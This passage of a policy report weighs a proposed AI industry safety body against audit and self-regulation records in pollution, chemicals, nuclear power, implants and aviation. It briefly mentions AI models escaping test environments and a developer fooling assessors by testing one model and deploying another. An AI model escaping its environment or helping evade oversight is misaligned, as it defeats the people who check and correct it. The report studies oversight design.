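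Appointing experts raises a similar problem. The people discussed for SAFA's scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject unusually well, but SAFA might have to decide whether METR qualifies as an auditor, and Christiano would be advising on rules for OpenAI. Some of the people discussed had not been approached, and either Barnes or Christiano could handle the conflict by stepping aside from particular decisions. Nguyen and colleagues want stricter conflict-of-interest rules and a stable career for evaluators, so that testing does not become a step toward a job at a developer.

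They also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government, and would set these boundaries before the first alarming result. They would rather certify a developer's processes and monitoring than a single test result, because models change quickly. Such a certificate would last longer, but it would have the same gap as ISO/IEC 42001, so the body would also have to keep testing models.

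### Antitrust and public authority

Competitors who write rules together can use them to keep others out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but asks "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own interest in how the rules are written. Still, if business customers came to expect SAFA's approval, a costly test could hurt a small developer more than a large one, even if the founders didn't intend it.

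US antitrust law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It generally allows technical standards, so a shared test for biological weapons risks would probably be legal. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers could buy. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would therefore be the hardest measure to defend legally, though it is perhaps the most valuable thing such a body could do in an emergency.

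Public supervision can reduce antitrust risk. Courts have often held that antitrust law gives way where the SEC actively oversees a securities body's conduct, but they don't do so automatically. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two nonmember Texas brokers without telling the brokers why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had given the brokers no fair hearing. SAFA could reduce its own risk with open membership, published criteria and a right of appeal, but for a slowdown the companies would want an exemption from Congress or a government order.

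Government backing raises a constitutional problem because a private body may help regulate other companies only if a public agency keeps control. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body that could bar a model from the market would therefore probably need an agency that could overrule it promptly, and that agency would need staff who understood the evidence.

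Supervision also has to survive changes in politics. Graham Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The 1996 case supports this view, because the SEC, not NASD's members, exposed the failure and forced the changes. The US nuclear operators' institute has a better reputation than NASD had, but it too works alongside a public regulator that can shut a plant down.

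SAFA's founders first wanted federal oversight and may still get it. Hassabis's plan allows for a voluntary start, and Congress could later adopt a voluntary body's tests if they were good. Until Congress acts, a developer could still release a model that had failed SAFA's tests or never taken them.

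## What audits and self-regulation achieved in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear plants and aircraft manufacturers have relied on private checks for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them. Voluntary programs have a mixed record, and the most admired one is backed by a government regulator.

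### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, but auditors need technical qualifications, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for false reports.

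In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average, often less than it cost to collect and analyze the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Engineers from independent colleges visited the plants unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate.

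Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants account for part of this estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

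The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% where a plant was slightly over. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the others.

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer.

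The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor probably carries over to AI, because AI auditors face the same temptation to please their clients. Under the Illinois act, Tarnfield's auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, but Tarnfield can still hire a more lenient auditor next year. Gujarat's old rules on qualifications and decertification, which resemble some safeguards people now propose for AI auditors, did not keep auditors' reports accurate. METR and Transluce have declined payment for some of their work, which removes part of the temptation, but developers still decide whether to give them access again.

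Spot checks would be harder to copy for frontier AI. A Gujarat auditor who invented one reading at each of ten plants had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that someone would repeat at least one of those measurements. If six frontier developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would mean checking about one a year across the industry. A second team would have to repeat part of nearly every audit to have a similar effect. The two teams would also need to agree on a method, whereas Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chemical at the same outlet.

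Random assignment of auditors could work if each assignment lasted several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of a frontier developer would.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry at first regulated itself without requiring outside checks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the whole industry fell. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a program called Responsible Care. From 1990, members had to adopt more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution and emergency planning, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress.

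King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members' plants with other American chemical plants, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by how dangerous each chemical was and adjusted for each facility's size and type of business. Members reduced pollution no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. This difference was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that the program did not help.

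Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox think membership worked as a "smoke screen", making careless companies look like careful ones. The association could expel members who ignored the rules, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, note that critics doubted it would, because it had never expelled anyone for this.

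The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the program probably hadn't caused the decline. Studies of the AI pledges lack such a comparison.

The program did protect reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the program began. That may have been reason enough for an industry worried about its image to keep the program.

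Responsible Care also appears to have made plants safer. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another statistical method put the figure at only 0.66 accidents. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods found fewer accidents among members. One plausible reason members cut accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

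If that explanation is right, AI developers might voluntarily protect their models well from theft, because theft would hurt them directly. They would have less reason to guard against misuse that mainly harms others.

In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory, and members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did a similar comparison for 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

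Certification may still have had an effect too small to detect. Laws covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so certifiers may have had little to add. The certificates also covered management systems and set no limit on pollution. They were modeled on ISO 14001, an environmental standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI. The evidence on ISO 14001 itself is more favorable. The two studies that Vidovic and colleagues consider most systematic found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others did.

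The Responsible Care studies suggest that adding an auditor to a voluntary AI safety program may not change what companies do. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits, but that figure doesn't show whether the audits reduce harm.

### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

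American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each member's plants and shares what it learns with the other members. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects plants separately and can shut them down.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO's inspection procedure. A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who had joined for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two on the report.

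INPO then pressures chief executives by showing them a ranking of the best and worst performers at a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, also credits numerical grades, confidentiality and the effect on insurance rates.

The NRC's power to shut down plants backs up this pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They draw on Joseph Rees, who wrote *Hostages of Each Other* and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care had nothing comparable to use against a member that ignored its codes.

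INPO has an excellent reputation. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

INPO's effect on severe accidents is harder to establish. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so researchers have no non-members to compare. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. It also quoted a warning that the NRC estimated the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. No American plant has had one since, but that estimate also implied about a 50% chance of no accident in those twenty years.

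INPO's methods could suit AI in some ways, because a few frontier developers already know one another well and a public failure at one can bring investigations of the others. But utilities could lend inspectors to one another partly because regulation limited competition between them, whereas AI developers would be letting direct rivals inspect their most valuable secrets. Safety also pays more reliably in a nuclear plant, where recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive. An AI developer that pauses training may lose ground to a competitor without any measurable benefit.

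INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. In April, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to cut inspections, partly because it considered the industry's safety culture strong. Regulatory oversight is one reason self-regulation works, so a regulator that cuts back because self-regulation is working may undermine it. American AI developers would start without a comparable regulator, though those that sell models in Europe have to consider the AI Office.

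### PIP implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. EU law required approval from a notified body, so PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

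PIP chose and paid its certifier, as Gujarat's plants did, but the information PIP withheld seems to have mattered more than any leniency by the certifier. PIP's purchase records could have exposed the industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier, called a notified body in EU law, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It had to do more only once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, but a manufacturer committing fraud will try to keep such evidence from the certifier. The EU has since made unannounced audits of implant makers compulsory.

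This case applies directly to AI because notified bodies may also assess AI in medical devices and other regulated products. A developer could commit a similar fraud by giving an assessor a well-protected model and running a different one. Even an excellent test would miss this unless the assessor could check that the tested model was the one in use. Embedded assessors who see only the records a developer selects have the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's inspectors.

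The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf, because it can't employ enough specialists. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual* called this a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. The safety record gave that view some support, since the number of major accidents a year fell by about two-thirds between 1955 and 1991 while air traffic grew at least tenfold. But many other things also improved over that period, so those figures don't show that delegation made flying safer.

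Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials deciding what pilots needed to know did not understand the change. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about it. As a result, pilot manuals did not mention the software.

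Divided loyalty made matters worse, because since 2009 Boeing had selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. Congressional investigators learned that some of these employees knew about an alarming simulator test, in which a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, but found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over who could act for it and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

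A government that relied on AI developers' own staff would run the same risk, probably to a greater degree. Boeing took years to develop the MAX, and the FAA still lost track of an important change. AI models change much faster, and any government evaluator would depend on developers to tell it which changes matter.

### Recurring conditions and how AI differs

| Case | Who did the checking | What they examined | Result |
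|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Auditors the plants chose and paid | Pollution | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, new system | Randomly assigned auditors, with spot checks | Pollution | About 6%, and less pollution |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Mostly the companies themselves | Their own progress | No faster cuts in pollution, but perhaps fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Management systems | No measurable effect |
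| INPO | Permanent inspectors and staff of other utilities | How each plant operates | Fewer unexpected shutdowns |
| PIP | A certifier PIP chose and paid | The quality system, on announced visits | Years of undetected fraud |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff | Design and test data | Two crashes |

Checks worked best where someone outside the industry could punish a company that ignored the findings. Gujarat's pollution regulator could close a plant, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to step in. The regulator also has to use its powers. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing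 market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Paying auditors and inspectors from a common source also helps. Gujarat's auditors earned the same base fee whatever they reported, and all of INPO's members pay for its inspections, so no single utility can threaten to hire a more lenient inspector. Even with common funding, checkers need to examine the source of the harm themselves, at times and in places the company did not choose. Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs also have a way to revise their rules as they grow.

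Frontier AI differs from these industries in having very few developers. One regulator could know them all, but an assessor would find it harder to risk offending one of so few clients. Researchers also can't run a trial like Gujarat's on six companies, though they could still randomize smaller things, such as which assessor examines which model or which results a second team repeats.

AI models can also change faster than industrial plants, and a model may change before its assessor has finished the report. In Gujarat, engineers typically repeated a reading about ten days after the auditor's visit and could assume that the plant was much the same. INPO's two-year cycle works because reactors change slowly.

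AI also lacks an agreed measure of harm. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because the government had collected emissions data from both members and non-members. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a count of escapes from test environments, but developers would need a common definition of an escape. Even a single company's count can be disputed, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

Most of these systems also took shape after a disaster. Before 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank that year with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a safety program within 54 days, and it has not lost a submarine certified under that program. The program requires certification throughout a vessel's life and separates the people responsible for cost and schedule from those who enforce safety.

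The first AI disaster might be too large to serve as a lesson, so the industry would have to learn from smaller failures, as INPO's members do when INPO shares lessons from its inspections. SB 53 helps little with this because its rules on reporting incidents are narrow.
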